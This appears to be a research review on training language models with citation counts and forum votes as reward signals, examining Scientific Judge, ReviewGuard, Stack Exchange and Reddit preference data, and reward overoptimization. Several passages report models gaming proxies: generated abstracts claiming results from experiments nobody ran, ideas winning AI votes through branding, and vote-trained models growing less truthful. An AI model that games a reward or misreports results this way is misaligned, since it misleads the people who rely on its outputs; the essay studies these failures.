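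Community Notes also provides evidence that rewarding agreement discourages dissent. In September 2022 it began scoring raters on whether their ratings matched the final outcome, and people needed a good enough score to write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Long-standing raters shifted more than newcomers, so new arrivals can't fully explain the drop, but Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter the following month may have contributed. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters who are consistent after accounting for their viewpoint, so that steady dissenters would keep their influence.

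### Two methods with one name

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the note term to train language models that write notes. A reward model would predict how various kinds of people would rate a draft, and the reward would be the expected note term calculated from those predictions. Human raters would still decide which notes X showed. X has accepted notes from AI writers since July 2025, but the paper does not test this training method.

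Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, or adopt a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. They suggest countering the blandness by also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research.

Two methods share the name "reinforcement learning from community feedback" but use very different feedback. One uses Community Notes ratings, and the other, by Tong and colleagues, uses citations. Community Notes raters can say that a note is unhelpful, and the formula discounts approval from people who share the note's viewpoint. A citation count doesn't record disapproval or adjust for viewpoint, so a hundred citations from one school of thought count as much as a hundred from several rival schools. A developer couldn't fix this just by favouring papers that rival schools both cite, because a rival may cite a paper to attack it.

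## Models trained on citation counts

Two research groups have used citation counts as the reward for training language models. Tong and colleagues trained one model to pick the more-cited of two papers, and another to propose research ideas that the first would pick. *ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to rate conference submissions by the citations they would later receive. All three models got better at these tasks, but they could have improved by learning what researchers value, what is fashionable, or both.

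### Picking the more-cited paper

Tong and colleagues trained their reward model, Scientific Judge, on 720,341 pairs of papers. In each pair, the losing paper has at least 8 fewer citations than the winning one, and at least 30% fewer. Physics accounts for 83% of the pairs, so the feedback comes mostly from physicists.

The main test uses pairs with a wider citation gap, in which the winner has at least 32 more citations than the loser and at least twice as many. The judge sees every pair in both orders and scores only if it picks the right paper both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, and always answering "A" would score 0%. The table shows results for the larger of the two main versions, which has 30 billion parameters.

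| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer-review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention scores | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The 2025 papers matter because a language model's training data may already include information about the success of older ones. In one printed example, the judge's output mentions that a software library had more than 10,000 citations. The starting model came out at the end of July 2025, so its training data can't include papers from that September onwards. Training still raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4% on 194 pairs from September to December, which shows that the judge can forecast citations.

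The model's accuracy also limits how many of these gaps could be luck. If chance alone had decided a share L of the pairs, the model could expect to get only half of those right, so its expected accuracy couldn't exceed 1 − L/2. At 81.4% accuracy, L is at most about 37%. Most twofold gaps therefore follow some pattern visible in a title and abstract, though that pattern could be fashion or fame. This counts against the idea that large leads arise mainly by chance as researchers copy each other's citations.

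Much of this skill doesn't require training on citations. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, scored 81.6% on the main test. Training may also improve scores partly by making models more consistent. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 5.3% to 61.9% after training. Its initial score was far worse than flipping a coin, so it must have been changing its answer when the papers swapped places.

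Tong and colleagues also trained versions on computer science papers alone. The larger version improved by 6.5 percentage points on physics papers, compared with 16.8 when the training data included physics. In mathematics it gained 3.4 points instead of 9.8. Some of what earns citations, such as offering a tool that many people can use, seems common to several fields, and some is probably specific to each field. But the computer science set is only about a tenth the size of the full one, which may also explain part of the gap.

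### Review scores and online attention

The results for review scores and online attention come closest to showing that the judge learned something broader than citation habits. But Tong and colleagues made the review-score test easy by comparing only submissions from the top and bottom 10% of each year's scores at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. The median gap was 6.1 points on a 10-point scale. In one pair, reviewers gave a 10 to a mathematical analysis of what a type of neural network can express and a 0 to a method for building a list of emotional words in Amharic.

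A modest correlation is enough for the judge to do well on such extreme pairs. If the judge's opinions and the review scores both followed a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.44, the judge would get about 88% of these pairs right, but only about 65% of random pairs. The real correlation may be somewhat higher, because a pair counted as right only if the judge chose correctly in both orders.

The attention scores come from Altmetric, a service that counts mentions in news stories, social media, blogs, patents and policy documents. The gaps in these scores were also large, at least 96 points and at least twofold. Altmetric's score measures how much people talk about a paper, whether or not they think it is right.

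Tong and colleagues take success on both measures as evidence that the judge learned patterns of scientific value. But the same results would appear if the judge had learned to recognise popularity. Good work may well impress reviewers, earn citations and get attention, but so can a paper on a fashionable topic with impressive benchmark results. Training produced a larger gain for review scores (11.8 points) than for attention (8.2), which slightly favours the scientific value explanation, though the two sets of pairs may not be equally hard.

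A better test would use pairs of papers on which the two measures conflict. For example, a developer could pair a paper that reviewers admired but few people discussed with one that reviewers disliked but many people discussed. A judge that had learned about quality rather than popularity should tend to pick the first. Tong and colleagues tested the two measures separately, on different papers, so their results can't show which of the two the judge had learned about.

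### Holding authors and topics constant

To check whether the judge merely recognises famous authors or popular topics, Tong and colleagues made two further sets of pairs. The first has 541 pairs, each made up of two papers linked to the same computer scientist and from the same subfield and three-month period. The second has 245 pairs of papers that a language model rated as similar in topic. Training improved the judge's accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points across both sets and both of its main versions.

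These controls make the simplest explanations less likely. If the judge had learned only that certain people or broad topics get more citations, it would have improved much less on pairs of papers that share them. Its input also excludes author lists.

But the controls apply only to the test pairs. The judge learned from 720,341 other pairs, whose labels still reflect the extra citations that an author's reputation brings. Suppose famous laboratories make a certain style of paper fashionable, and other researchers adopt it and cite one another. The judge can learn that papers in this style get more citations. If one computer scientist then writes two papers, only one of them in that style, the judge will pick that one and will usually be right, even though the style gets more citations because of other people's fame.

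Status can also show in a title or abstract. In one pair from 2025, the judge described Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models as a product announcement and the competing paper as "a strong research contribution". But it picked the Gemini report, partly for its "brand power", and that report did receive more citations. In another case, it counted OpenAI's reputation in favour of a paper on generating music. A model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of how it reached an answer, but a good forecaster would use clues like these because they help predict citations. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their controls cannot remove every bias in citations.

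### Proposing ideas

The second model, Scientific Thinker, writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study to a highly cited paper. Its reward came from comparisons by the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of the judge, which scored 77.3% on the main citation test.

To test the generator, Tong and colleagues asked three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to vote on which of two ideas would get more citations. They compared the trained 30-billion-parameter generator with the model it started from, using 200 papers from the training period and 200 later ones. They also trained a version using rewards from the judge's starting model, which had no citation training.

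| Source of the reward | Wins, same period | Wins, later papers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Same model before citation training | 73.0% | 70.5% |

A generator that had learned nothing would win about 50% of the time. With the judge trained on citations, the generator beat that level by 31.5 points on papers from the training period and by 33 points on later papers. With the untrained judge, the gains were 23 and 20.5 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from optimising ideas to score well with a language model, without any citation data. Training the judge on citation labels added the other 8.5 and 12.5 points.

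Even that addition depends on votes from other language models, which answered the same question as the reward model. Tong and colleagues defend the three-model vote by showing that it picks the more-cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the vote works on papers people wrote and published, but weaker evidence that it works on text from a model trained to write for a similar judge. The three voting models and the judge may favor the same phrases or kinds of idea, and the generator could win votes by supplying them.

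The printed examples suggest that the voters responded to branding and ease of adoption. Given a paper on the limits of a training method for reasoning models, the trained generator proposed rewarding a model for exploring answers it was unsure about. Gemini 3 Pro voted for this idea partly because it was "better-branded". GLM-5 voted for it because researchers could adopt it with little effort, and GPT-5.2 gave a similar reason. Ease of adoption is a real virtue in a method and brings citations, but a good name also brings citations without improving the science.

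The generated abstracts also include results from experiments that nobody has run. The abstract for this idea includes the claim that the method recovers correct answers that were previously out of reach in mathematics, coding and science. The starting model invented results too, so invented results alone can't explain why the trained version won, but voters were comparing them along with the ideas. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the ideas experimentally and suggest testing some of them in future work.

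### Rating rejected papers

ReviewGuard is meant to help editors notice submissions that reviewers undervalue. Rasool and colleagues first trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on 16,861 submissions to conferences such as ICLR and NeurIPS, together with their reviews. The model learned to write a review and give a rating from 1 to 10. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 5,567 accepted papers whose later citation counts they knew.

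The reward in this second stage depends on how close the rating comes to a target:

target = min(10, citations / 5)

reward = 10 − 1.8 × |rating − target| + bonus

The bonus is 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the model rates it at least 7, and 0 otherwise. Rewards below 1 count as 1.

A paper with 20 citations has a target of 4. One with 200 has a target of 10, because the target stops rising at 50 citations.

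| Rating | Reward if the paper has 20 citations | Reward if the paper has 200 citations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 4.6 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 14 |

For the paper with 200 citations, raising the rating from 6 to 7 triples the reward, because it earns the bonus. For the paper with 20 citations, any rating above 4 reduces the model's reward, so the model should rate it 4 even if it contains a flawless proof.

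*SciTaste-Bench* describes citations as heavy-tailed, meaning that a few papers have vastly more than the rest. The cap keeps those few from setting the scale for the rest. But the formula doesn't adjust for a paper's age or field, so a two-year-old theory paper has to reach the same 50 citations as a six-year-old paper on image recognition.

Rasool and colleagues tested the model on 2,365 papers that a conference had rejected and that later appeared elsewhere. The rank correlation between the model's ratings and the papers' citation counts was 0.612, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. At that level, the model would put roughly seven out of ten random pairs of papers in the right order.

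They also report a correlation of 0.776, but only for the 1,000 papers in this group that ended up with the most citations. An editor can't know whether a new submission will be among them, so 0.612 is the better guide to how the model would perform. Rasool and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.79 on a random fifth of the 2,365 papers, which fits poorly with both figures. A random fifth should score close to the 0.612 for the whole group, and a difference this large would hardly ever arise by chance. They don't explain it, which is a reason to treat all these figures with some caution.

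On the 1,000 most-cited papers, the original human ratings correlated with citations at 0.492. This comparison is unfair to the reviewers because they weren't trying to predict citations, and some papers may have improved a lot between rejection and publication. A simple statistical model that used the title, abstract, topic, year, venue and authors' records reached 0.53, so beating human reviewers at this task doesn't require much insight into a paper.

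ReviewGuard did much better than that simple model. Its advantage also held within each of five research areas and after adjusting citations for field and year, so ReviewGuard isn't just detecting which fields are large. But when Rasool and colleagues removed the main text and left only the title and abstract, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.776 to 0.741. Even with the main text included, the model saw just the opening pages, and an error in a proof or an experiment would usually come later.

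ReviewGuard misses most of the successes it is meant to find. Of the 211 rejected papers that later had at least 29 citations, it rated only 20 (9.5%) at 7 or more. Human reviewers had rated 1.4% that highly. ReviewGuard gave 7.7 to MMBench, a test for models that interpret images, which reviewers had rated 5.25 and which later had 1,618 citations. It gave only 6.6 to CogVLM, an image-reading model with 697 citations.

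Three annotators also compared reviews that the model wrote of 40 papers before and after the citation training, without knowing which were which. They preferred the later reviews 52% of the time and the earlier ones 31%, and found the later ones more useful to an editor. They rated the later reviews slightly lower for factual accuracy, at 3.84 out of 5 compared with 3.92. With only 40 papers, that drop could be chance, but nothing suggests that learning to predict citations made the model better at checking facts.

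Rasool and colleagues call citations "a noisy attention proxy" and say they don't treat them as a measure of rigour or novelty. They admit that training and testing on the same quantity is circular, and warn that using the score to accept or reject papers would invite authors to rewrite titles and abstracts to raise it.

### Asking experts instead

One way to avoid the circularity is to ask experienced researchers which work is better and check whether models agree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this in *TASTE* for AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. Ten researchers rated 135 proposals written by a language model, first alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

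Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Among ratings that a researcher felt strongly confident about after discussion, agreement rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs with a clear gap in scores. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

Fable 5, the best model tested, matched 60% of the labels. Most of the others, including Opus 5 and the leading version of GPT-5.6, were close to the 50% that guessing would give.

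General-purpose models can therefore predict citations well but struggle to predict what these experts prefer. But each citation pair contains two finished papers, one at least twice as successful as the other, while the proposals in the 92 pairs all came from one model and probably differ less in quality. Some models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about 10 percentage points. The expert test didn't include Scientific Judge, so it can't show whether training on citations would help.

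The recorded discussions show why the researchers' labels differed. In 17% of the disagreements, someone had misread the proposal, which discussion can fix. In 23%, the researchers made different factual predictions, such as how well a technique would work on new cases. In another 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Those last disagreements are about values, and neither a citation count nor a majority vote records them.

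Other tests from 2026 separate qualities that a citation count combines. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 1,099 research proposals from ICLR submissions and labels them with reviewers' scores for soundness alone. A model can't do well on these labels just by predicting which topics will be popular, unless the reviewers confused popularity with soundness.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested in *IdeaTaste* whether models propose the kind of research that people go on to do. They gave six language models the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers published in 2026, using how closely those papers resembled one another as a benchmark. The proposals reached only 18% of that benchmark for ideas and 26% for cited literature. The models often identified the problems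 researchers were working on but rarely their specific approaches.

To check whether proposals that resemble no human paper are opportunities everyone missed, Zhong and colleagues had experts rate AI proposals and real papers without knowing which were which. Those proposals did worst. Overall, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. If this is also true of Scientific Thinker's ideas, a language model that compares abstracts will overrate them, because abstracts show presentation best. Zhong and colleagues include Tong and colleagues' judge among the model-based methods they consider not yet reliable, but they didn't test it. Their own standard is what a field goes on to publish, which isn't always what it should have worked on.

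Some researchers who use citations to measure taste share these doubts. *TastyBench* (2025), an early project on whether models can recognise promising AI research, defined taste as the ability to predict how quickly a paper gathers citations. The models it tested did badly, and the project's summary calls citations a flawed proxy.

However, expert judgement and citations clearly overlap. In the study of quantum-algorithm researchers, a shared ranking that drew partly on later citations predicted the scientists' own choices fairly well. To measure the overlap, someone could test Scientific Judge on expert-rated pairs before and after its citation training, and separately check the pairs where the experts preferred the less-cited work.

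### A forecast of reception

Scientific Judge was prompted to say which of two papers "has a higher citation count", not which is better, and it learned to answer that question. A model could answer it perfectly without sharing any of the researchers' values.

In one printed example, the judge compared a report on Kimi k1.5, a language model with high scores on popular benchmarks, with a paper that used computer-checked proofs to build a more trustworthy way of training AI systems. It called the second paper rigorous and valuable but too specialised to attract many citations, and correctly predicted that the Kimi report would be cited more. Tong and colleagues praise the judge for not "overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield". The answer deserves that praise as a citation forecast, but it would be wrong as a statement of what researchers value if they think the specialised paper is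 better science and have no reason to cite it.

The generator does more than forecast, because training makes it more likely to propose ideas that the judge predicts will win. It has acquired something like a preference for ideas that look citable. A scientist who chose every project by how citable it looked might have a successful career, but colleagues would hesitate to say she had good taste.

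A forecast of a paper's citations is still useful if people treat it only as a forecast. A library could use it to decide which new papers to buy access to, and a company could use it to guess which methods its engineers will soon need. It could also help with the neglect that worries Rasool and colleagues. If an editor has independent evidence that a paper is sound, and the forecast is that hardly anyone will cite it, the editor can see that the paper may need help reaching readers. This requires keeping the judgement of soundness separate from the citation forecast, which is impossible once a developer has trained a model to treat the forecast as the measure of quality.

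## Models trained on forum votes

Developers were already training models on forum votes in 2021, and they have since used far more votes than citations. Many of these votes are on programming or mathematics answers, where developers can check whether the popular answer is right. This makes it easier to see what a model has learned from the votes, though with such technical subjects it is harder to tell whether the model has learned anything about values.

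### Practising on public comparisons

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used votes to make up for a shortage of paid comparisons. They added a stage, called preference model pretraining, between ordinary language training and training on a small set of human judgements. In this stage, the model trains on public comparisons, of which the team collected 5.8 million from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia comparisons use edits instead of votes. Each one pairs a passage before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism, and the repaired version counts as better.

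For Stack Exchange, they gave each answer a score:

score = log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer

Because of the logarithm, each extra point takes about twice as many votes. An answer with 7 upvotes scores 3, one with 15 scores 4, and one with 31 scores 5. Answers with 7 and 9 upvotes both score 3, so they don't form a pair. But if the asker accepted the answer with 7, it scores 4 and wins. Wang and colleagues count acceptance as only one additional upvote. Under their rule, the accepted answer has 8 votes and loses to the one with 9, which reverses the label.

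After this initial training, Askell and colleagues trained the models on small sets of examples from tests of summarising, common sense and ethics. With 500 pairs of examples, models with more than about a billion parameters did clearly better on average with the initial training than without it. With 5,000 pairs, the benefit was smaller.

Training on votes on programming questions helped models judge whether an action is morally acceptable, probably because they learned a general skill of telling good text from bad rather than the forums' values. Models that had learned only to mark the winner of each pair as good and the loser as bad did better on the later tests than models that had learned a forum's ranking, by about 5 percentage points with 500 examples and 2 with 5,000. Askell and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned one ranking must partly unlearn it when a new task ranks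 things differently.

Models trained at this stage only to predict the winners eventually did worse than models that had skipped the stage, perhaps because they had learned trivial clues such as length. The stage helped consistently only when the models also learned to imitate the winning text.

### The advantage of posting early

A comment that appears early has more time to collect votes, so it may score higher for reasons unrelated to what it says. In 2023, researchers at Stanford published the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a collection of 385,000 Reddit comparisons that includes a pair of comments only if the one with the higher score was posted later. If a comment posted at nine o'clock gets 40 points and one posted at eleven gets 60, the later comment is recorded as preferred. If the later comment gets only 30, the researchers discard the pair because they can't tell whether readers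 preferred the first comment or just saw it more.

This rule doesn't remove the effect of voters copying one another. According to the dataset's description, people might vote differently if they couldn't see the public scores, and the winning comment isn't necessarily the more factual one.

The dataset comes from 18 boards, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. A language model trained on it picks the comment with more votes 72% to 73% of the time, but does poorly on boards unrelated to those it learned from. According to *Data Checklist* (2024), comment length helps predict which comment gets more votes, but doesn't account for everything a model can learn from the text. The researchers who built the dataset chose boards where answers had some objective basis and weren't entirely about personal experience. That was sensible for measuring helpfulness, but it excluded many of the boards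 where people mostly discuss how to live.

Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, use an example from this dataset to show what a plain preference pair leaves out. Someone on a baking board asks why recipes contain so much sugar, having just halved it in a cheesecake. A comment explaining how sugar balances the richer ingredients has 101 votes. Three others, mostly from people who also use less sugar, have 15, 14 and 9. Instead of recording only which comment won, Cho and colleagues set the probability that the first comment is better at

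(v1 + c) / (v1 + v2 + 2c),

where v1 and v2 are the votes and c controls how much evidence it takes to move the probability away from 50%. With c = 1, the probability is 91% for 101 votes against 9, 60% for 14 against 9, and 52% for 15 against 14.

In their tests, an AI judge compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model. Using the vote counts raised one model's win rate from 42% to 52% but made no clear difference to another's. The formula treats the votes as if 110 people had each chosen between the two comments, though some may have upvoted both.

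### Fifteen million pairs

Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba and Fudan University, studied whether reward models keep improving as developers add more votes. They first compared three forums by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The table shows how often each version picked the answer that a test counted as better. They included ArmoRM, an existing reward model, for comparison.

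| Source of the training data | Preferences of chatbot users | Questions with known answers | Preferences labelled mainly by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 59.5% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 66.1% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 76.7% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 75.0% |
| ArmoRM | 60.2% | 64.3% | 72.3% |

Wang and colleagues found that votes on mathematics alone worked nearly as well as votes from all of Stack Exchange, and they conclude that human preferences carry over from one subject to another. The Stanford researchers found poor transfer between boards, but they were predicting votes on other boards, whereas Wang and colleagues were predicting which of two chatbot answers was better. Mathematics voters and chatbot users may both want correct, complete answers, which would be enough to explain Wang and colleagues' result even if the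 two groups shared few other values.

Pairs that differed by one or two votes produced about the same results as pairs that differed by eleven or more, except on two tests, where the results differed by a few points in opposite directions. So developers who use Stack Exchange may not need large vote gaps, which can concentrate manipulated items among the winners.

Wang and colleagues also tried removing pairs that an existing reward model ranked differently from the voters. This raised the Quora version from 66.1% to 76.1% on the GPT-4 test but hardly changed the Stack Exchange version, which they attribute to Stack Exchange's stricter moderation. They kept these pairs because filtering them out makes the labels match the existing model's rankings, so a new model trained on the labels largely copies the existing one.

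The main experiment used about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs to train models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models were evaluated by their loss on each test, which is the average penalty for giving the preferred answer a low probability.

| What the test requires | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting flawed answers | Loss fell steadily | Loss fell steadily | Loss fell steadily |
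| Picking the correct answer to questions in areas such as mathematics and coding | No improvement | Small falls on two of six tests, rises on some harder ones | Loss fell on all six |
| Matching people's or GPT-4's subjective preferences | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend |

The flawed answers in the first row contained planted factual errors, were incomplete, or were well written but off topic. On these tests the loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the training data reduced it by roughly the same percentage. On the subjective tests, however, the loss soon levelled off or even rose. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also found limits to adding data, as a reward model trained on nearly all the popular open preference datasets combined did no better than one trained on a curated mixture.

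### Style or correctness

Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains much of the flat result. People and AI judges often prefer longer answers with more headings and lists. The vote-trained models relied heavily on length at first, but less as training went on. Early in training, a model picked the winning reply 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. Accuracy on shorter winners then rose, while accuracy on longer winners stayed about the same. A model that has stopped favouring long answers will lose points on a test whose judges still favour them.

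To check this, Wang and colleagues adjusted the test results for length and formatting. This greatly changed the results based on the preferences of chatbot users and GPT-4, and put the largest model ahead of the middle one on most of the subjective tests. But the loss still didn't fall as the number of votes grew. On comparisons by trained annotators following careful guidelines, the adjustment changed little, and there was still no trend. Style can therefore explain why larger models seemed no better, but not why more votes didn't help. They leave that question open, and suggest that voters and test judges may differ in other ways too.

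Another possible explanation is that models trained on Stack Exchange votes learn mostly which answers are correct, and much less about what people value. Most of the site's content is about programming and mathematics, where voters can often tell whether an answer works. If votes mainly reflect correctness, more of them should improve results on the first two kinds of test but not the third, which is what happened.

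The results of further training also fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained 72-billion-parameter models on about 7,000 expert comparisons, with and without first training them on the votes. Training on the votes first raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on a coding test and 7.2 on a mathematics test, but by only 1.9 on the preferences of chatbot users and 0.8 on a GPT-4 test of helpfulness.

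One example shows how a model could do badly on a subjective test by preferring the correct answer. A chatbot user asked whether, if a divides b and c divides d, a + c must divide b + d. This is false, because 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. One answer gave a false proof and the other a counterexample like this one. The user preferred the false proof. The vote-trained model scored the correct answer 2.6 points higher, or about 93% confidence, which counted as a serious mistake on the test. If many labels are like this, a model's loss will rise as it grows more confident about correct answers.

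Mistaken labels can't be the only explanation, because other training data worked better on the same test. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 800,000 pairs from a general preference dataset matched chatbot users' choices 65.5% of the time, versus 62.8% for one trained on the same number of Stack Exchange pairs. Those users evidently had some consistent preferences that the votes didn't reveal.

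The best evidence against the correctness explanation comes from creative writing. When Wang and colleagues used their reward models to train a chatbot, training those models on votes first improved the chatbot's creative writing score by 4.6 points, more than its mathematics score (2.3) but less than its coding score (7.9). The scores came from Alibaba's own tests, which use an AI judge, so the gain in creative writing may partly reflect a better grasp of instructions. Still, the gain suggests that the votes contain some information about good writing.

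To separate the two explanations, researchers would need pairs of answers that match in correctness, length and formatting but differ in what they treat as important. One answer might advise a parent to let a teenager take a risk, and the other might advise the parent to forbid it. As the models train on more votes, their loss on these pairs should fall if style had been hiding their progress, but stay flat if they had mostly been learning correctness. Researchers could also train one model on votes from programming boards and another on the same number of votes from boards about parenting or disputes at work. If only the second improved, the limitation would be the subjects people had voted on rather than votes themselves.

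*Beyond Correctness* (2025) took a similar approach to creative writing, using pairs of texts matched on objective quality. Reward models that output a score directly picked the preferred text only 52.7% of the time, and larger ones did no better. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning first reached 81.8%. Wang and colleagues' models score directly, so a null result on the proposed test might show only that this kind of model is unsuited to the task. It would be worth testing both kinds.

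Votes may not favour correct answers on every site. Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, trained a reward model on 400,000 Reddit comments from 14,000 communities, counting a comment as successful if its score was at least 40% that of the comment it answered. They used this reward model to train six language models. All six got better at recognising humour, though the largest gain was from 0.498 to 0.527 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models also became less truthful on a test of common misconceptions. This happened even when the training prompts came from ordinary chatbot conversations and contained no Reddit text, so Scott and Roberts attribute the problem to the reward itself. In the same study, a reward model with extra information about each comment predicted votes better but produced worse language models.

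### Votes in a suicide support community

In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) trained a model to draft supportive replies using votes from r/SuicideWatch, a moderated Reddit board where people talk about suicidal thoughts and others respond. They treated a high score as a sign that the community found a reply supportive. The model is meant to help volunteers write replies, not to answer people by itself.

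They started with an existing 7-billion-parameter chatbot, Mistral, and trained it in three stages:

1. It learned to imitate 42,503 comments, which were among the three highest-scoring replies to each post.
2. It learned from 4,390 preference pairs. Some set a comment in the top 2% by score against one in the bottom 15%, with a gap of at least 15 points. Others set a popular human comment against a reply that the model had written after the first stage.
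3. It learned from another 675 pairs based on ratings by paid participants, who scored replies from 1 to 5 for readability, empathy, connection, practical guidance and safety.

After the second stage, participants rated the model's replies far above the original Reddit comments, with averages of 4.36 versus 2.93 for empathy and 4.47 versus 3.15 for safety. These ratings don't establish that votes are a good guide to supportiveness, because Kim and colleagues report no human ratings of the original Mistral model or of the model after the first stage. Mistral may already have written warmer replies than most Reddit users. The trained model probably kept much of its earlier style, since its writing scored 0.98 on a formality scale where the Reddit comments averaged 0.53.

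The third stage's contribution is easier to estimate, though not from the headline figures. Kim and colleagues report that the model's lead over Reddit comments on connection grew from 48% to 109%. But the second round of ratings used different posts, and the Reddit comments scored much lower (1.94 instead of 2.69), while the model's own score rose only from 3.98 to 4.06. GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model, provides a steadier comparison because participants rated its replies in both rounds.

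| Quality | Lead over GPT-5-nano after training on votes | Lead after adding human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Connection | +0.11 | +0.09 |
| Practical guidance | −0.35 | −0.08 |
| Safety | −0.05 | −0.10 |

The human ratings seem to have helped mainly with practical guidance, where the model had been well behind. Perhaps voters on this board care more about warmth than advice. But the 675 pairs also included replies by GPT-5-nano, which was already good at practical advice, so the model could have learned by copying it. The small differences in the other rows could be due to chance.

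Kim and colleagues also built a second model that revises a volunteer's draft. It learned from rewrites by GPT-5-nano, without using votes to choose the better text. Participants preferred its revisions to the original comments 82% of the time, about as often as they preferred GPT-5-nano's. The researchers' instructions for the rewrites excluded any mention of crisis hotlines, a decision they made without using the community's votes.

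The reply-drafting model scored high for empathy in an outside test of counselling replies, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. It also scored higher than three larger models for unsolicited medical advice (0.10, compared with 0.01 to 0.05). Votes are a poor safeguard against this fault, because readers without medical training may upvote advice that a professional would consider unsafe.

Kim and colleagues warn that upvotes may reflect "what feels good to bystanders rather than what is most helpful". Their paid participants were also bystanders, and the study didn't measure whether any reply helped someone in distress. The people who wrote the original posts could judge that better. If some of them marked the replies that had helped them, as ChangeMyView users mark the comments that changed their minds, developers could check whether voters had upvoted the same ones.

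## What training to raise these counts distorts

The first five assumptions concern items that people have already cited or voted on. Assumption 6 is that the link between a count and endorsement still holds once developers train a model to raise the count. A simple model shows how this link can weaken even if nobody cheats and the reward model predicts counts perfectly.

Suppose the count an output would receive is the sum of two independent parts. One is endorsement, or how widely readers would accept what the output expresses. The other is everything else that attracts citations or votes, such as humour or a fashionable topic. Both parts follow a bell curve with an average of 0, but endorsement has a variance of 1 and the other part a variance of 4. The count is still a useful signal, since the output with the higher count in a random pair is also the more widely endorsed about 65% of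 the time.

Suppose a developer generates 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest count. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The count has a variance of 5, so its standard deviation is about 2.24 and the chosen output's count is about 5.6 above the mean. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that under these conditions each of the two parts contributes to this increase in proportion to its variance. Endorsement therefore rises by a fifth of 5.6, or about 1.1, and other appeal by about 4.5. Choosing the output with the highest endorsement would have raised endorsement by about 2.5.

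| Outputs to choose from | Gain in endorsement | Gain in other appeal | Gain in endorsement if chosen directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 6.9 | 3.9 |

In this model, endorsement never falls, no matter how strictly the developer selects. But the winning output stands out mainly for its other appeal, and it stands out more as selection gets stricter.

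### When more selection makes things worse

Endorsement can fall if outputs with more of the other appeal tend to get less endorsement, as might happen with mockery. If the correlation between the two is −0.25, choosing the output with the highest count out of 100 raises endorsement by only 0.6. At −0.5 endorsement doesn't change, and at −0.75 it falls by 0.9 while the count still goes up. A developer could detect a correlation that strong beforehand, because higher counts wouldn't go with higher endorsement among ordinary outputs either.

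Rare, extreme outputs are harder to catch. Suppose the count exactly equals endorsement for 99 outputs in 100, but the other one contains a trick that raises its count enormously, by an amount unrelated to endorsement. Whenever a set of outputs includes any with such a trick, the one with the biggest trick has the highest count.

| Outputs to choose from | Average endorsement of the winner |
|---|---|
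| 10 | 1.4 |
| 25 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 |

Choosing the output with the highest count out of 1,000 would do no better than choosing at random, but a developer who checked 50 outputs would probably find no tricks and conclude that the count was perfect.

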